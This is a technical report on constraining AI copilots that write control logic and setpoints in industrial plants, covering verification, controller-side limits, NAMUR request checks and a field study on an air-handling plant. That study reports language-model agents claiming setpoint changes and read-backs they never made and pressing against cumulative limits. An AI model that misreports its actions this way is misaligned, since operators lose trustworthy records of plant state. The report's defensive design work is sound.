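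Such a bypass can happen without bad intent. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case based on a refinery coking plant, where a controller had to use a setpoint of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when the flow transmitter failed. If both conditions held, the failure value took priority. A program from another AI system set the failure value correctly, but a later line overwrote it with 500 if the flow reading was also low. The program compiled, and each line looked reasonable on its own.

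So the numeric limits of setpoint and tuning authority have no equivalent here. The worst a new program can do to the example reactor is anything the valves and pumps can physically do. What still holds is in separate equipment:

- The safety instrumented system trips the reactor at 195 °C, provided that nobody can load its logic through the copilot's account.
- A relief valve opens at its set pressure whatever the controller does.
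- A mechanical stop on the cooling valve could keep it from closing below 20%. In the example above, the first scan would then have left the valve at 20% instead of 0%.

A mechanical stop also prevents operators from shutting off the cooling when they have good reason to, such as during start-up. The other protections act only when the plant is already in trouble, so a faulty program could make off-grade product for days without triggering them.

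### How well language models write control code

The first attempts to generate PLC programs with language models had modest results. *LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024) raised the success rate from 47% to 72% by feeding the results of automatic checks back to the model. *Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) divided the work among several cooperating AI agents. On the paper's 23 programming tasks, according to Kersting and Benndorf, the system reached a verifiable rate of 68% on easy tasks and 42.3% on medium ones with GPT-4o.

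Two papers from 2026 used more tasks and newer models. Tu and colleagues tested their system, SemaPLC, and three older ones with seven language models. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues ran programs from eight models alongside hidden reference programs and compared every output after every scan. Their method, CycleGen, has a model write five candidate programs and a set of tests, then picks the candidate that does best on those tests.

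| System | Test | Average result | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents4PLC, run by Tu and colleagues | 117 stand-alone programs | 63.9% | Formal proof of at least 80% of the stated properties |
| SemaPLC | The same 117 | 72.6% | The same |
| SemaPLC | 65 additions to existing projects | 52.2 out of 100 | Share of sampled outputs that match a reference program |
| Four earlier approaches, run by Chen and colleagues | 301 programs | 72.1% | All outputs match the reference after every scan |
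| CycleGen | The same 301 | 83.3% | The same |

In the tests by Chen and colleagues, 84% of the programs from the four earlier approaches compiled, so about 12% compiled but failed to match the reference. When they simply asked the models for code, the pass rate fell from 87% where the reference had 20 lines or fewer to 49% where it had more than 80. The median reference had 29 lines. Plant control programs are often far longer, so these averages probably overstate how well the models would do on them, although models released since the tests may do better.

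A program could also pass despite serious mistakes. Under the 80% threshold that Tu and colleagues adopted from Agents4PLC, a program with five stated properties passes if it satisfies four. The fifth could be the requirement that the cooling valve open when the reactor overheats. Their project test did not score alarm and fault outputs. In the detailed results for one model, 24.4% of checks found a wrong value even with all of SemaPLC's own checks switched on. Most of those were in scenarios that pushed an input past its limit, when correct logic matters most. Tu and colleagues also report that the system has cut PLC development time by an average of 45% across several of their own companies' projects, but that figure doesn't show how well the programs ran.

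Neither paper tested replacing one program with another on a running plant. Chen and colleagues started every scenario in a fresh session with the specified initial values. Of the 157 behavioral failures they classified, they attributed 9 to initialization. That count could miss a program like the one that closes the cooling valve, because such a program could match its reference in every scenario.

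### Checks before loading

A check applies only to the exact version tested. SemaPLC discards all earlier results after any change to the program and confirms that the delivered file is identical to the one it last compiled. A plant should apply the same rule to the file it loads. Otherwise, a copilot could fix a comment and a starting value after the tests, and the old approval would appear to cover both changes.

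**Comparison with the approved version** shows every difference between the new program and the last approved one, including changes nobody mentioned. The plant needs a trustworthy copy of the approved program, and the copilot must not be able to write to it. Software such as the backup agent described in Copia's *Rockwell Studio/RSLogix 5000* can keep this copy for Rockwell controllers. The comparison doesn't show whether a difference is safe. In the valve example, the new starting value would appear as one line, and a reviewer would have to recognize its effect. A reviewer can realistically do this in a ten-line change but is much less likely to if the copilot has rewritten the whole module, so it makes sense to limit how much a copilot may change at once.

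**Static rules.** A program can check the code without running it. For the reactor, it could check that only one place writes to the cooling valve, that every setpoint passes through the clamp, and that every PID block reads back its valve position. The last rule would catch the 0% mistake. Such rules take little effort to run and apply the same way every time, but they cover only the mistakes that engineers thought of. Passing rules that only look for the right names and numbers is weak evidence of correct behavior. Among the older systems that Tu and colleagues tested, LLM4PLC had the best average score on this kind of text check and the worst when the programs ran.

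In simulation against a plant model, the new program runs on a test controller connected to a simulated reactor. Version 2.06 of Rockwell's Design Studio can load a project onto an emulated controller on demand, according to Rockwell Automation's *System features*. Controls, Drives & Automation's *AI‑orchestrated system design* (2026) previewed a trade-fair demonstration in which AI agents test a controller project on a simulated factory before any hardware is involved. Running the program can reveal mistakes that are easy to miss when reading the code. In the coking-plant case, SemaPLC's first version used 2,500 where the requirement called for 500, and a test with low flow exposed the error.

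Simulation finds the 0% valve only if it begins with a hot reactor and the valve at 45%. A test that begins with an empty plant will pass. How often the test checks the outputs also matters. Chen and colleagues found that checking only the last scan of each scenario would have missed 98 of the 157 failures, and checking every fifth scan would have missed 34. In one program, a reset brought the outputs back into agreement after two wrong scans. Two wrong scans might not affect a slow temperature loop, but they could affect a pump that starts for those two scans.

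**Formal verification of stated properties.** A model checker works through the possible states of a program, not just the scenarios somebody chose for a simulation, and either proves a property or finds a case that violates it. For the reactor, a property might be that the cooling valve is at least 80% open whenever the temperature is above 185 °C. But the result covers only the properties somebody wrote down. For example, the program that starts with the valve command at 0% would pass a check that the command always stays between 0 and 100%.

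The properties can also be wrong. PLC engineers who reviewed the 117 Agents4PLC tasks for Tu and colleagues found defects in the checks for 43 of them. Some properties contradicted each other, and some were true of any program. In a separate analysis of 32 SemaPLC programs that contained timers, the tools gave inconclusive results for all 174 properties. Control programs use timers constantly, for purposes such as alarm delays and sequences, so a plant might get no answer for some of its most important logic.

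Combining the checks helps, but some errors still get through. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt SemaPLC with GPT-4o, its checks accepted 75 programs, six of which failed the scan-by-scan comparison. They caution that the rebuilt version isn't a complete reproduction, so the original may do better or worse.

### Letting the copilot set parameters of approved blocks

A plant can avoid most of the problems with downloads by not letting the copilot write logic. Engineers write, test and load a block once, with a few adjustable parameters and fixed limits on each. The copilot then changes only those parameters, which requires no download, so the block doesn't initialize again and move the valve.

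Suppose the engineers add a feedforward block that opens the cooling valve as soon as the feed rises. It adds $g$ points of valve travel for each m³/h of feed above 20 and subtracts the same for each m³/h below. They limit $g$ to between 0 and 2. The feed setpoint can differ from 20 by at most 5 m³/h, so if the feed follows its setpoint, even the worst choice of $g$ moves the valve by no more than 10 points from where the best choice would have put it. Du and Chan give the general form of this argument:

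$$\|\Delta u\| \le L\,\|\delta\|$$

where $\delta$ is the error in the parameters, $\Delta u$ the resulting error in the command to the plant, and $L$ a constant that depends on the control law, 5 in this example. The bound requires a control law that stays the same and responds smoothly to its parameters. A new program changes the control law itself, so the old $L$ no longer means anything. A parameter that selects a sensor or reverses the direction of control also breaks the rule, because one small change in its value can turn the command around completely.

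A copilot limited to approved blocks can still make mistakes if it chooses how to connect them. *Spec2Control* (2025) presents a system that builds control diagrams from a library of ready-made blocks and reports more than 97% correctness against a baseline. Kersting and Benndorf cite 98.6% for correct connections. That is impressive for a first draft, but if mistakes were independent, a diagram with 50 connections would be entirely correct only about half the time. One wrong connection could attach the temperature loop to the wrong valve.

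A copilot restricted to changing parameters can't correct a mistake in the control logic or add a loop for a new pump, but it can still draft those changes in a project for an engineer to check and load.

### Whether Rockwell's AI can start a download

Design Studio, which has two AI tools, shows that division between writing code and loading it. One tool, covered in Rockwell Automation's *FactoryTalk Design Studio Copilot*, is a chat assistant that explains a project and creates or changes its code on request. The other is AI Agent, which Rockwell Automation's *Streamlining System Design with AI Agents in FactoryTalk Design Studio* describes as new in version 2.05 and able to turn a specification into working control logic.

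Some of the commands appear to act only on the project, although their names suggest that they reach the plant. An engineer can ask the Copilot to "allocate" a program to a controller. A speaker in OEM Magazine's *Rockwell Automation’s FactoryTalk Design Studio Adds Generative AI Copilot* explains that this adds the code to the controller's default task and that deployment is separate. Rockwell Automation's *Use the AI Agent to plan and build a project* describes the Agent's "Execute plan" command as building the project according to the plan. Neither tool has a documented command that loads a controller. In the documented procedure, a person opens the Deploy center, selects the controllers and starts the load.

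According to Rockwell Automation's *Enable Project Access*, the Project Access setting determines whether the Copilot and the Agent can read and modify a project, and it is on by default. Turning it off affects only the open project and the user's own account, so a colleague's AI tools can keep changing the same project. The setting has no stated effect on deployment.

As documented, Rockwell's AI can write control code but can't start a download. However, the documentation doesn't expressly rule out downloads, and a later version could add the command. An outside AI agent that operates a web browser under an engineer's login could presumably press the Deploy button itself. Other systems already connect writing code to downloading it. The copilot that Kersting and Benndorf built can load code onto the PLC once the engineer explicitly confirms the download, and their comparison of seven systems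 also lists deployment for Siemens's engineering copilot and Spec2Control.

The Copilot can explain safety-related code but not modify it. Only users with the Safety Engineer role may change such code. Rockwell Automation's *User roles and access* adds that nobody can deploy anything while a project contains unauthorized safety changes. An ordinary loop, such as the reactor's temperature controller, lacks these protections even if it has to control a lot of heat.

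A plant can make the separation firmer with Rockwell's own features. Rockwell Automation's *Role permissions* lists Deploy and Go Online as separate permissions, and an administrator can create custom roles. Engineers could do all their AI-assisted work under a role that has neither permission, and a different person could review and load the result. They could also leave the controller's switch at RUN, which blocks deployment from Design Studio whether a person or the AI starts it. Someone would then have to go to the cabinet to turn the switch before each download and remember to turn it back afterward.

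## Keeping the limits out of the AI tool's reach

If a copilot can't download logic, it can't replace the controller's program, so engineers can put the limits on its writes in that program. It is easier to put them in the copilot itself, as Arif and Rahim did with the gain ranges in their motor test.

### From the language model to the valve

Suppose the copilot on the example reactor works out that 167 °C would give a better yield than 165. Its write takes several steps to reach the loop:

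1. The language model produces a request, such as "set the reactor temperature to 167".
2. The copilot's code turns the request into a tag (the name of a variable in the control system) and a value.
3. The code sends both to an interface server, often an OPC UA server, under a user account. The server checks whether that account may write the variable and passes the value on.
4. The controller stores the value, and the temperature loop uses it at its next execution.
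5. A result code goes back to the copilot.

Errors can enter at any of these steps. *A Setpoint Write Is Not Actuation* (Das, 2026) lists several, including a value of 80 that arrives as 800, a tag that belongs to a different device, and a command that waits in a queue until its work permit has expired.

The result code can also mislead. OPC Foundation's *5.11.4 Write* defines a success code for cases where a value has reached an intermediate system but the server doesn't know whether it reached its final destination. A copilot that treats this code as proof of delivery may report a setpoint of 167 °C while the loop is still using 165 °C.

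### Five places for a limit

Engineers can put the limit of 150 to 180 °C at almost any point on this path.

| Where the limit is | What it catches | What gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot's instructions | Most bad requests, as long as the model follows its instructions | A model error, or misleading text in a document the copilot reads |
| Copilot's code | Bad values sent through that piece of code | Another function in the same copilot, an edit to the code, or another program using the same account |
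| Operator screen | Bad values that people type on that screen | Every write that doesn't go through the screen, including the copilot's |
| Interface server | Bad writes from any program connected to it | A second server, the engineering station, or a direct connection to the controller |
| Controller | Bad writes by any network route, if the loop takes outside setpoints only from the checking logic | A logic download, a change to the stored limit, or direct write access to the loop's own setpoint |

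The limit on the operator screen is the easiest to overestimate, because the copilot never sends its changes through that screen. If an engineer types 250 and the screen rejects it, that doesn't show that the reactor is protected from the copilot.

*Secure PLC Coding Practices* (2021), a list of twenty programming rules for industrial controllers, recommends limiting values on the operator screen and checking them again in the controller, because an attacker can send values to the controller without using the screen. A copilot could bypass the screen in the same way, even if it isn't hostile. Plants also tend to manage changes to screen programs less strictly than changes to controller programs, so someone can remove a screen limit without much review. The list cites the Oldsmar setpoint of 11,100 as a value that the controller's code should have ruled out.

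The controller is also the best place for a check that depends on the plant's state, since it already has the current mode and measurements. A server would have to fetch them, and they could change before the write arrived.

Limits farther from the controller are still useful. If the copilot's code rejects 250 °C, the model gets an immediate explanation and the controller has one fewer request to process. But nobody should count on those limits when deciding how much authority to give the copilot.

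### Conditions for independence

A limit in the controller is independent of the copilot only if the copilot can't change it. Many products let outside programs write some limits but not others. Beckhoff's *TF8400 TwinCAT 3* (2025) describes a library of ready-made controller blocks in which outside programs can only read the minimum and maximum of a requested value over OPC UA, but can read and write the alarm limits. A copilot with access to everything the library exposes couldn't raise the 180 °C setpoint limit, but it could move the alarm from 185 to 194 °C.

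The information a check relies on needs the same protection as the limit. If the copilot supplied the time of its last write, a wrong timestamp could make a four-minute wait look like ten. The clock, the current setpoint and the mode should come from the controller.

The copilot also needs its own account, with a short list of variables it may write. For the example reactor, the list could contain a request number, the name of the parameter, the requested value and a counter that shows the copilot is still running. It would not include the loop's real setpoint. OPC UA roles can enforce such a list on servers that support them. *Secure PLC Coding Practices* suggests separate areas of controller memory for reading, for outside writes and for checking those writes, which also simplifies the firewall rules.

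That account should have no engineering rights, and its connection shouldn't be able to configure the controller. If an outside company needs to exchange data with a plant and the plant can't restrict the connection in other ways, *Secure PLC Coding Practices* suggests putting a separate controller in between. A plant could do the same for a copilot by running the checks on a small controller and letting the main one read only the accepted setpoints. This gives stronger separation, but it adds another device that can fail.

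Finally, engineers have to decide what happens when the link fails. If the counter on the example reactor stops changing for a minute, the controller could stop accepting requests, alert the operator and hold the current setpoint. It should also discard any pending request, because a move to 169 °C that made sense before a 20-minute outage may not make sense afterward. If a loop's setpoint has to follow changing conditions, the controller would need a formula or a safe default instead of the last value.

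Beckhoff's library has a setting called OSLevel that serves part of this purpose. When it is set to zero, only the local operator panel can control the equipment. The controller's own logic may set it to zero if the controller loses its link to the control room. But OSLevel is writable over OPC UA, so it shouldn't be on the copilot's list either.

### A receiving block

A receiving block is logic inside the controller that checks every request before it reaches the loop. The version below is an illustration, and no vendor or standards body has published it in this form. It assumes the loop runs in automatic, so the loop's own setpoint limits still apply to any request the block passes.

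When the request number changes, the block does the following:

1. Copy the request into memory that the copilot can't write, and use only the copy from then on.
2. Check that the parameter is on the permitted list, which here contains only the temperature setpoint.
3. Check that the loop is in automatic and that an operator has switched copilot writes on.
4. Check that the value is a valid number from 150 to 180 °C.
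5. Check that it is no more than 2 °C from the current setpoint.
6. Check that at least 10 minutes have passed since the last accepted write.
7. Check that the value is no more than 5 °C from the baseline, which is the last setpoint that a person entered.
8. Check that no operator has changed the setpoint in the past 30 minutes.
9. If every check passes, write the value to the loop. Otherwise leave the setpoint alone.
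10. After a write, read the loop's setpoint back and compare it with the request.
11. Record the time, the old value, the request and the result, and send the copilot the result with the reason for any refusal.

The numerical conditions in steps 4 to 8 are

$$150 \le r \le 180,\quad |r-s| \le 2,\quad t-t_w \ge 10,\quad |r-b| \le 5,\quad t-t_o \ge 30$$

where $r$ is the requested setpoint, $s$ the current one, $b$ the baseline, $t$ the time in minutes, $t_w$ the time of the last accepted write and $t_o$ the time of the last operator change.

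The copy in step 1 prevents the copilot from changing a value after the block has checked it but before the block writes it. Without the copy, a request for 167 °C could pass every check, and the copilot's next message could replace it with 176 °C before the block wrote the value to the loop.

Step 4 requires a valid number because a failed calculation can produce a special value called "not a number", and any test of whether that value is larger or smaller than another comes out false. A program that rejects values below 150 or above 180 would therefore let it through, but one that accepts only values from 150 to 180 would reject it.

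For step 8, the block can compare the loop's setpoint with the last value the block wrote. If they differ, someone else has changed the setpoint. This check misses an operator who re-enters the same number to confirm it, so a button on the operator's screen to pause the copilot would also be useful.

### Five requests, starting from 165 °C

An operator set the reactor to 165 °C at the start of the shift, hours ago. The copilot then sends five requests.

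| Time | Request | Current setpoint | Step (limit 2) | Wait (limit 10 min) | Distance from 165 (limit 5) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 172 °C | 165 °C | 7, too large | No earlier write | 7, too far | Refused |
| 10:01 | 167 °C | 165 °C | 2 | No earlier write | 2 | Accepted |
| 10:05 | 169 °C | 167 °C | 2 | 4 min, too soon | 4 | Refused |
| 10:11 | 169 °C | 167 °C | 2 | 10 min | 4 | Accepted |
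| 10:21 | 171 °C | 169 °C | 2 | 10 min | 6, too far | Refused |

The refusal at 10:00 doesn't start the waiting time, because nothing in the plant has changed.

At 10:21, only the cumulative limit prevents the copilot from going above 170 °C. Without that limit, it could continue in permitted steps and reach 180 °C at 11:11, 70 minutes after its first accepted write. The copilot can still request 170 °C or lower, and an operator who agrees that 171 °C is better can enter it by hand. That entry becomes the new baseline, so the copilot can later go up to 176 °C. The screen should show the operator this consequence.

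The example uses a ten-minute wait to keep it short, but a loop that takes 45 minutes to settle needs a longer one. If the copilot could also write the feed setpoint, the block would need a limit on the calculated heat release too.

### Clamping or refusing a request

The block above rejects a bad request. It could instead clamp the value, changing a request for 172 °C to 167 °C, the nearest value the step limit allows.

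If the block clamps the setpoint without reporting the change, the copilot still records it as 172 °C. The reactor settles at 167 °C, so the loop appears to fall 5 °C short. The copilot might then request 177 °C to compensate, and the block would raise the setpoint to 169 °C. Another attempt would raise it to 170 °C, the cumulative limit. The copilot may by then have told the operator that the reactor is running at 172 °C.

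A server that clamps a value can report that it did so. OPC UA has a result code for this, which OPC Labs' *GoodClamped Field* defines as meaning that the server accepted the value but clamped it. Since this is one of the "good" codes, a program that checks only whether a code is good or bad treats the result as an ordinary success. In *How to Detect OPC UA Foundation success codes*, an engineer posting as JackLin had set a range for each user role and clamped any value outside it. He had read in the help file that the system sends the clamping code, but he couldn't find a way to detect it and tell the user why the number had changed.

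Reading the value back helps only if the copilot reads the setpoint that the loop is using. Beckhoff's blocks replace an out-of-range request with the limit, but their read-back variables return the "current, unmodified value specification". After a request for 250 °C, they would apparently return 250 even if the loop were using a lower limit. The manual also warns that a reset request flag shows only that the block has read the request, not that the request had any effect.

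The copilot also needs accurate reports of refused writes. OPC Foundation's *5.11.4.4 StatusCodes* has separate codes for a value out of range, a variable that isn't writable and a user without permission. A copilot could reasonably try a smaller move after an out-of-range code but should stop after a permission error. However, the server may send its code before the receiving block has run. A "good" code then confirms only that the request was delivered, and the block may still refuse it. The block therefore needs its own result variable that includes the request number, so that the copilot can match each result to its request.

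*Secure PLC Coding Practices* lets the engineer choose whether the controller replaces a bad value with a harmless default or refuses it, keeping the last correct value and logging the event. In its example of a default, any valve pressure outside 0 to 100 becomes 0. But 0 would be a poor default for the example reactor's temperature setpoint. Unless the loop's own low limit caught it, the cooling valve would open fully and the reactor would get too cold to use up its feed.

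Clamping an out-of-range write to the nearest limit suits an optimizer that recalculates every minute and reads the result each time, since part of a useful move is often better than none. Refusing the write is the better default for a copilot that makes a few separate decisions a day, because the plant stays in a state that somebody chose.

### NAMUR's Verification of Request

NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in process plants, has developed a more general version of such a check. Its open architecture separates a plant's core control system from monitoring and optimization software. NAMUR's *NE 177 is newly published* (2021) describes a security gateway that lets data flow out to that software without compromising the control system. Recommendation NE 178, Verification of Request (current edition dated March 10, 2025), covers requests from that software back to the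 control system.

Pakala and Diedrich, in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, describe the steps from the draft stage, and the summary of the published version from Valve World Expo lists the same five. On the example reactor, they would work like this:

1. In authentication and authorization, a server confirms that the request comes from the copilot and that the copilot may send requests.
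2. In verification, the server tests the request against yes-or-no rules written by the plant's owner.
3. In mapping, software translates "raise the reactor temperature to 167 °C" into a write to a particular variable.
4. In acceptance, a second server, next to the control system, checks whether the plant is ready. It might refuse if a person who has to watch the change isn't there.
5. In mapping verification, that server checks whether the change is still needed and possible, then passes it to the control system.

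The copilot communicates only with the outer server and never has to use the plant's variable names, so it can't pick the wrong one, though the mapping software still can. Both servers timestamp and store every request and answer.

If one request contains several changes, the system makes all of them or none. On the example reactor, if a copilot request combined a higher temperature with a lower feed while the feed controller was in manual, the system would reject both changes. The order of the changes would still matter, because the feed has to come down before the temperature goes up.

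Under NE 178, the requester also learns what happened to its request, but not how the plant works inside. This makes sense for outside software. A plant's own copilot could use more detail, such as "wait six more minutes". Knowing a limit does no harm if the copilot can't change it.

Pakala and Diedrich's water-tank prototype accepts only two requests, to open or to close the tank's inlet valve, and it refuses to close the valve if the water is below the midpoint between its two level thresholds. After accepting a request to close the inlet, it also closes the outlet valve. It then reports success, assuming both writes worked. In a real plant, the tool would need to read the valve positions back before reporting anything.

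Outside programs have read-only access to the tank's OPC UA server in this design, so they can't bypass the check. On a plant that left the server writable, they could bypass it, but a receiving block in the controller would still protect the loop.

Commercial use seems to be at an early stage. Yokogawa's *Verification of Request*, an undated post written after demonstrations in 2017 and 2018, reported that nobody had yet sold a complete system with feedback into the control system. The demonstrations sent maintenance advice to operators' screens rather than sending setpoints to control loops. In December 2025, PROFIBUS & PROFINET International was still recruiting members for a new working group on implementing the concept (*Call for Experts*).

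### An August 2026 proposal for single-use permission

Das's proposal addresses the narrower problem that the write reaching the plant may differ from the one that was approved. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and has no standing as a standard. Das describes himself as an independent inventor and mentions a related patent filing. Like any Internet-Draft, the document has an expiry date, in this case February 28, 2027.

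In his design, a protected service checks each write and issues a single-use permission for one device, one variable, one value with its units, and one mode. The last software that can refuse the write checks it against the permission, uses up the permission, and only then lets the write through. In the draft's example, permission to set a pressure controller to 8.0 bar lasts five seconds and can't authorize 18.0 bar, or 8.0 bar on the controller next to it.

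This would catch some errors that a receiving block misses. Suppose an operator approves a move from 165 to 163 °C, but a software fault sends 167. The block would accept 167 because it is within every limit. Under Das's design, the write would fail because the value wouldn't match the permission. Neither method can check whether 163 °C was a good setpoint to approve.

Das estimates that the final check takes well under 1 to 5 milliseconds but reports no measurements. He wants it only for supervisory and AI writes, not inside the fast control loop. He also suggests that a plant can start by putting the check in a gateway, which would be quicker to install and leave the controllers unchanged. The check would then be at the server level, where a program that could reach the controller directly would bypass it, so Das requires the plant to close every such route or list it as an exception.

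### Acceptance tests

Before enabling copilot writes, engineers can test the block by sending bad requests from a simple script that uses the copilot's account. They should leave the language model out of the test, because its own instructions would filter out many of these requests and the results would show little about the controller.

| Test | Result that passes |
|---|---|
| Send values just inside and just outside each limit | The block accepts only those inside |
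| Send text, an empty value and "not a number" | Refusal with a reason |
| Change the value while the block is checking it | The block uses its own copy |
| Try to write every variable on the server | Only the variables on the copilot's list accept a write |
| Try other servers, ports and engineering programs from the copilot's computer | No write gets through |
| Have an operator enter 163 °C, then request 165 | Refusal for 30 minutes |
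| Disconnect the copilot while a request is waiting | An alert, and no write then or after reconnection |
| Restart the controller with the setpoint at 169 °C | The baseline is still 165, and copilot writes stay off until an operator enables them |
| Block the final write to the loop | The block reports that the read-back failed |

The two tests that look for other writable variables and other routes matter most, because one forgotten variable can make the rest irrelevant. It is also easy to forget to test a restart. If the block restarted with the current 169 °C as its new baseline, the copilot could go up to 174 °C without anyone's approval.

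Most of these tests belong on a test controller, because a failed test on the live loop would disturb the reactor. After installation, engineers can repeat the example's five requests on the live loop while an operator watches.

They also have to repeat the tests after every logic download, since a download can remove the block or reconnect the loop around it. Between tests, a checksum (a short number calculated from the program) can reveal an unannounced change. *Secure PLC Coding Practices* suggests comparing it with the approved program's checksum, for example once a day. It advises against calculating the longer cryptographic versions on the controller, because the extra work can crash some controllers.

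### Upkeep, controller load and refused moves

The illustrated block needs six numbers for each setpoint: two range limits, a step, a waiting time, a cumulative limit and a pause after operator changes. A copilot with 100 setpoints would need 600, and more if the limits differ between start-up and normal running. Somebody has to review them whenever the plant changes. If fouling cuts the example reactor's cooling capacity, a cumulative limit of 5 °C that was safe last year may now be too large.

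The checks take very little computing time, but many controllers stop if a scan takes too long, so engineers should compare scan times before and after adding a large number of blocks. *Secure PLC Coding Practices* recommends showing the scan time on the operator's screen because an unexplained change can mean that somebody has altered the program. Refusing requests also takes time, and a copilot stuck in a loop could send thousands of bad requests a minute, so the server should limit how many it passes on.

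The block will also reject some good setpoint changes. If part of the cooling fails while the reactor is at 169 °C, the copilot may correctly request 160 °C, but that change exceeds the 2 °C step limit. Reaching 160 °C in permitted steps would take 40 minutes. An operator can enter 160 °C at once. Engineers could also allow larger steps downward than upward, as long as the 150 °C minimum still prevents unreacted feed from collecting.

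A plant can measure in advance how often the block would refuse good requests by running it for a month with its final write switched off. The block records which requests it would have accepted, and engineers review the refusals. Results from the cumulative check may be misleading in this trial, because the setpoint never moves and the copilot may keep requesting the same first step. If the engineers disagree with many of the refusals, the limits may be too tight, but if they agree with most of them, the copilot isn't ready to write.

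## Evidence from plants where AI writes setpoints

Few published accounts describe an AI system writing to running equipment, and most come from companies that sell such systems. An exception is *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026), which came out in October from the Korea Institute of Energy Research. Joo and Kim let language-model agents change setpoints on a real air-handling plant and recorded every command, including those that checking software rejected.

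### The Korean air-handling plant

The plant supplies very dry air to a test chamber. Battery factories need similar air for their dry rooms, and Joo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated generation of experimentally validated digital twins*, attribute roughly 43% of the energy used in battery cell manufacturing to supplying it. A PLC controls the plant's commercial drying unit, air handler and chiller. Several research groups use the plant daily, so a bad setpoint could spoil an experiment, but the plant is far less dangerous than an exothermic reactor.

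Joo and Kim mainly studied how best to give an agent knowledge about a plant. They wrote a text of about 45,000 characters on the plant's sensors, the links between its machines and lessons from past incidents, and tested four models on replayed plant records. With this text in the prompt, the models still made the most tempting misreading in about one trial in five, compared with two in five when they had only the names and units of the measurements.

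The live runs that followed were exploratory. Most used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with about 750 billion parameters, and some used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol. In each run, the agent had one goal and could write one setpoint. One goal was a dew point, the temperature at which moisture in the air begins to condense. Drier air has a lower dew point.

| | Dew-point task | Temperature task |
|---|---|---|
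| Goal | Raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber from below −24 °C to between −24 and −21 °C | Raise the chamber temperature by 0.6 °C, with any rise from 0.3 to 0.9 °C counting as success |
| Setpoint the agent could write | Air handler humidity, 3 to 7% | Supply-air temperature, 15 to 21 °C |
| Runs | 8 | 6 |
| Runs that reached the target | 8, in 15 to 21 minutes | 4, in 57 to 65 minutes |

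Every command passed through the same safety layer, which checked it in this order:

1. The setpoint is on the list for this run.
2. The value is within the permitted range.
3. No person has written to the plant recently.
4. The change satisfies the plant software's guard on automated changes, which has absolute limits, a maximum step, hourly and cumulative limits, and a waiting time.

If a command passed, the layer wrote the value and read it back. It recorded every command, whether accepted or refused. These checks closely resemble those of the illustrated receiving block, although that block runs inside the controller. The cumulative limit for the supply-air temperature was 3 °C, but Joo and Kim don't give the step size or the waiting time.

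A run ended when the agent declared that it had finished, ran out of time or received five refusals in a row, or when one of the plant's own safety rules stopped it. The test software then restored the original setpoint.

### What the 25 refusals measure

The layer received 61 commands in the 14 runs and refused 25 of them, or 41%.

| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| Setpoint not on the list for the run | 15 (chilled water 11, drying rotor 3, fan 1) |
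| Cumulative change too large | 9 |
| Step too large | 1 |

Joo and Kim told the agents the goal but not which setpoint they could change or how far, so the agents had to find out by trying. The 41% figure therefore doesn't show that 41% of their commands were dangerous. In one dew-point run, the agent asked to change the rotor setpoint, was refused, and ten seconds later raised the humidity setpoint from 5 to 6%. The 11 requests for chilled water were also reasonable, because the plant's documentation advises adjusting that setpoint together with the supply-air temperature. A copilot given its permissions in advance would probably send fewer such requests.

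The refusals for cumulative change are more worrying because the agent sometimes kept requesting changes after it had reached the limit. In one temperature run, it did so until five consecutive refusals ended the run.

Every run used the layer, so nobody knows how many of the 25 commands would have caused trouble without it, and possibly none would have. The permitted range, the hourly limit and the waiting time led to no refusals. Neither did the check for recent human writes, because nobody else wrote to the plant during the runs.

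### How far to trust the 12 successes

The agents reached the target in 12 of 14 runs. If the runs were independent, the true success rate could plausibly be from 57% to 98%. All the runs were on one plant and most used one model, so the success rate on other plants is even more uncertain.

The dew-point runs are more convincing. All eight reached the target within 21 minutes of the first accepted write and stayed there until the run ended. In one, the agent raised the humidity setpoint from 5 to 6%, then lowered it to 5.5% when the dew point approached the top of the range, much as an operator might.

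The temperature runs are harder to interpret. According to Joo and Kim, each extra degree on the supply-air setpoint eventually warms the chamber by 0.15 to 0.2 °C, and the time constant is about 3 hours. For a simple first-order response, the rise after time $t$ is

$$\Delta T = k\,\Delta s\,\big(1-e^{-t/\tau}\big)$$

where $k$ is 0.15 to 0.2, $\Delta s$ is the setpoint change and $\tau$ is 3 hours. Raising the setpoint by 3 °C, the cumulative limit, would warm the chamber by only 0.13 to 0.17 °C in the first hour. Yet four runs recorded a rise of at least 0.3 °C in about that time.

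The response figures are approximate, but the gap is large enough to suggest that something else was also warming the chamber, which may have been drifting upward by itself. The two unsuccessful runs began with the chamber above its equilibrium temperature, after daytime experiments, so any drift would have worked against the agent. A few runs in which nobody changed the setpoint would have shown how much of the rise the agent caused.

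### Setpoint changes that never happened

In at least four of the 14 runs, the agent reported setpoint changes it had not made. In the worst case, a temperature run, the agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, four of them with values it claimed to have read back. It twice detected that the setpoint had not moved and attributed this to the plant.

Joo and Kim also had two models check the agents' factual claims against the evidence available at each turn. For GLM-5.2, between 24 and 68% of the claims in a run had no support. For gpt-5.6-sol, which took readings from the plant at every turn, the range was 4 to 19%. One of the checkers was gpt-5.6-sol, which therefore checked its own claims, but the other was a Claude model and its scores for each run were very similar.

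Changes outside the model can fix part of the problem. In two runs, the test software put current readings into every prompt and prompted the agent again whenever it answered without using a tool. In those runs, 31 to 38% of claims were unsupported, compared with 47 to 59% in similar runs without these measures, though the two runs were also shorter.

Such false reports could do harm even if every limit worked. Suppose an operator of the example reactor sees the cooling water getting warmer and asks the copilot to lower the setpoint from 175 to 165 °C. The copilot says it has done so and reports a read-back of 165. No command reached the controller, so no check was triggered, and the reactor is still at 175 °C. The operator has to confirm the change on the control system's own screen. Joo and Kim likewise recommend treating the safety layer's log, never the agent's account, as the record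 of what happened.

### Where the Korean safety layer ran

Joo and Kim don't specify which machine runs the safety layer, but their description suggests that it is software upstream of the PLC. A server beside the plant hosts the language-model assistant, logs measurements and serves a web page where operators can change setpoints. They also warn that on industrial equipment, an agent's unsuitable commands "would reach the controller" unless an independent layer blocked them, which implies that the layer checks commands before the controller receives them.

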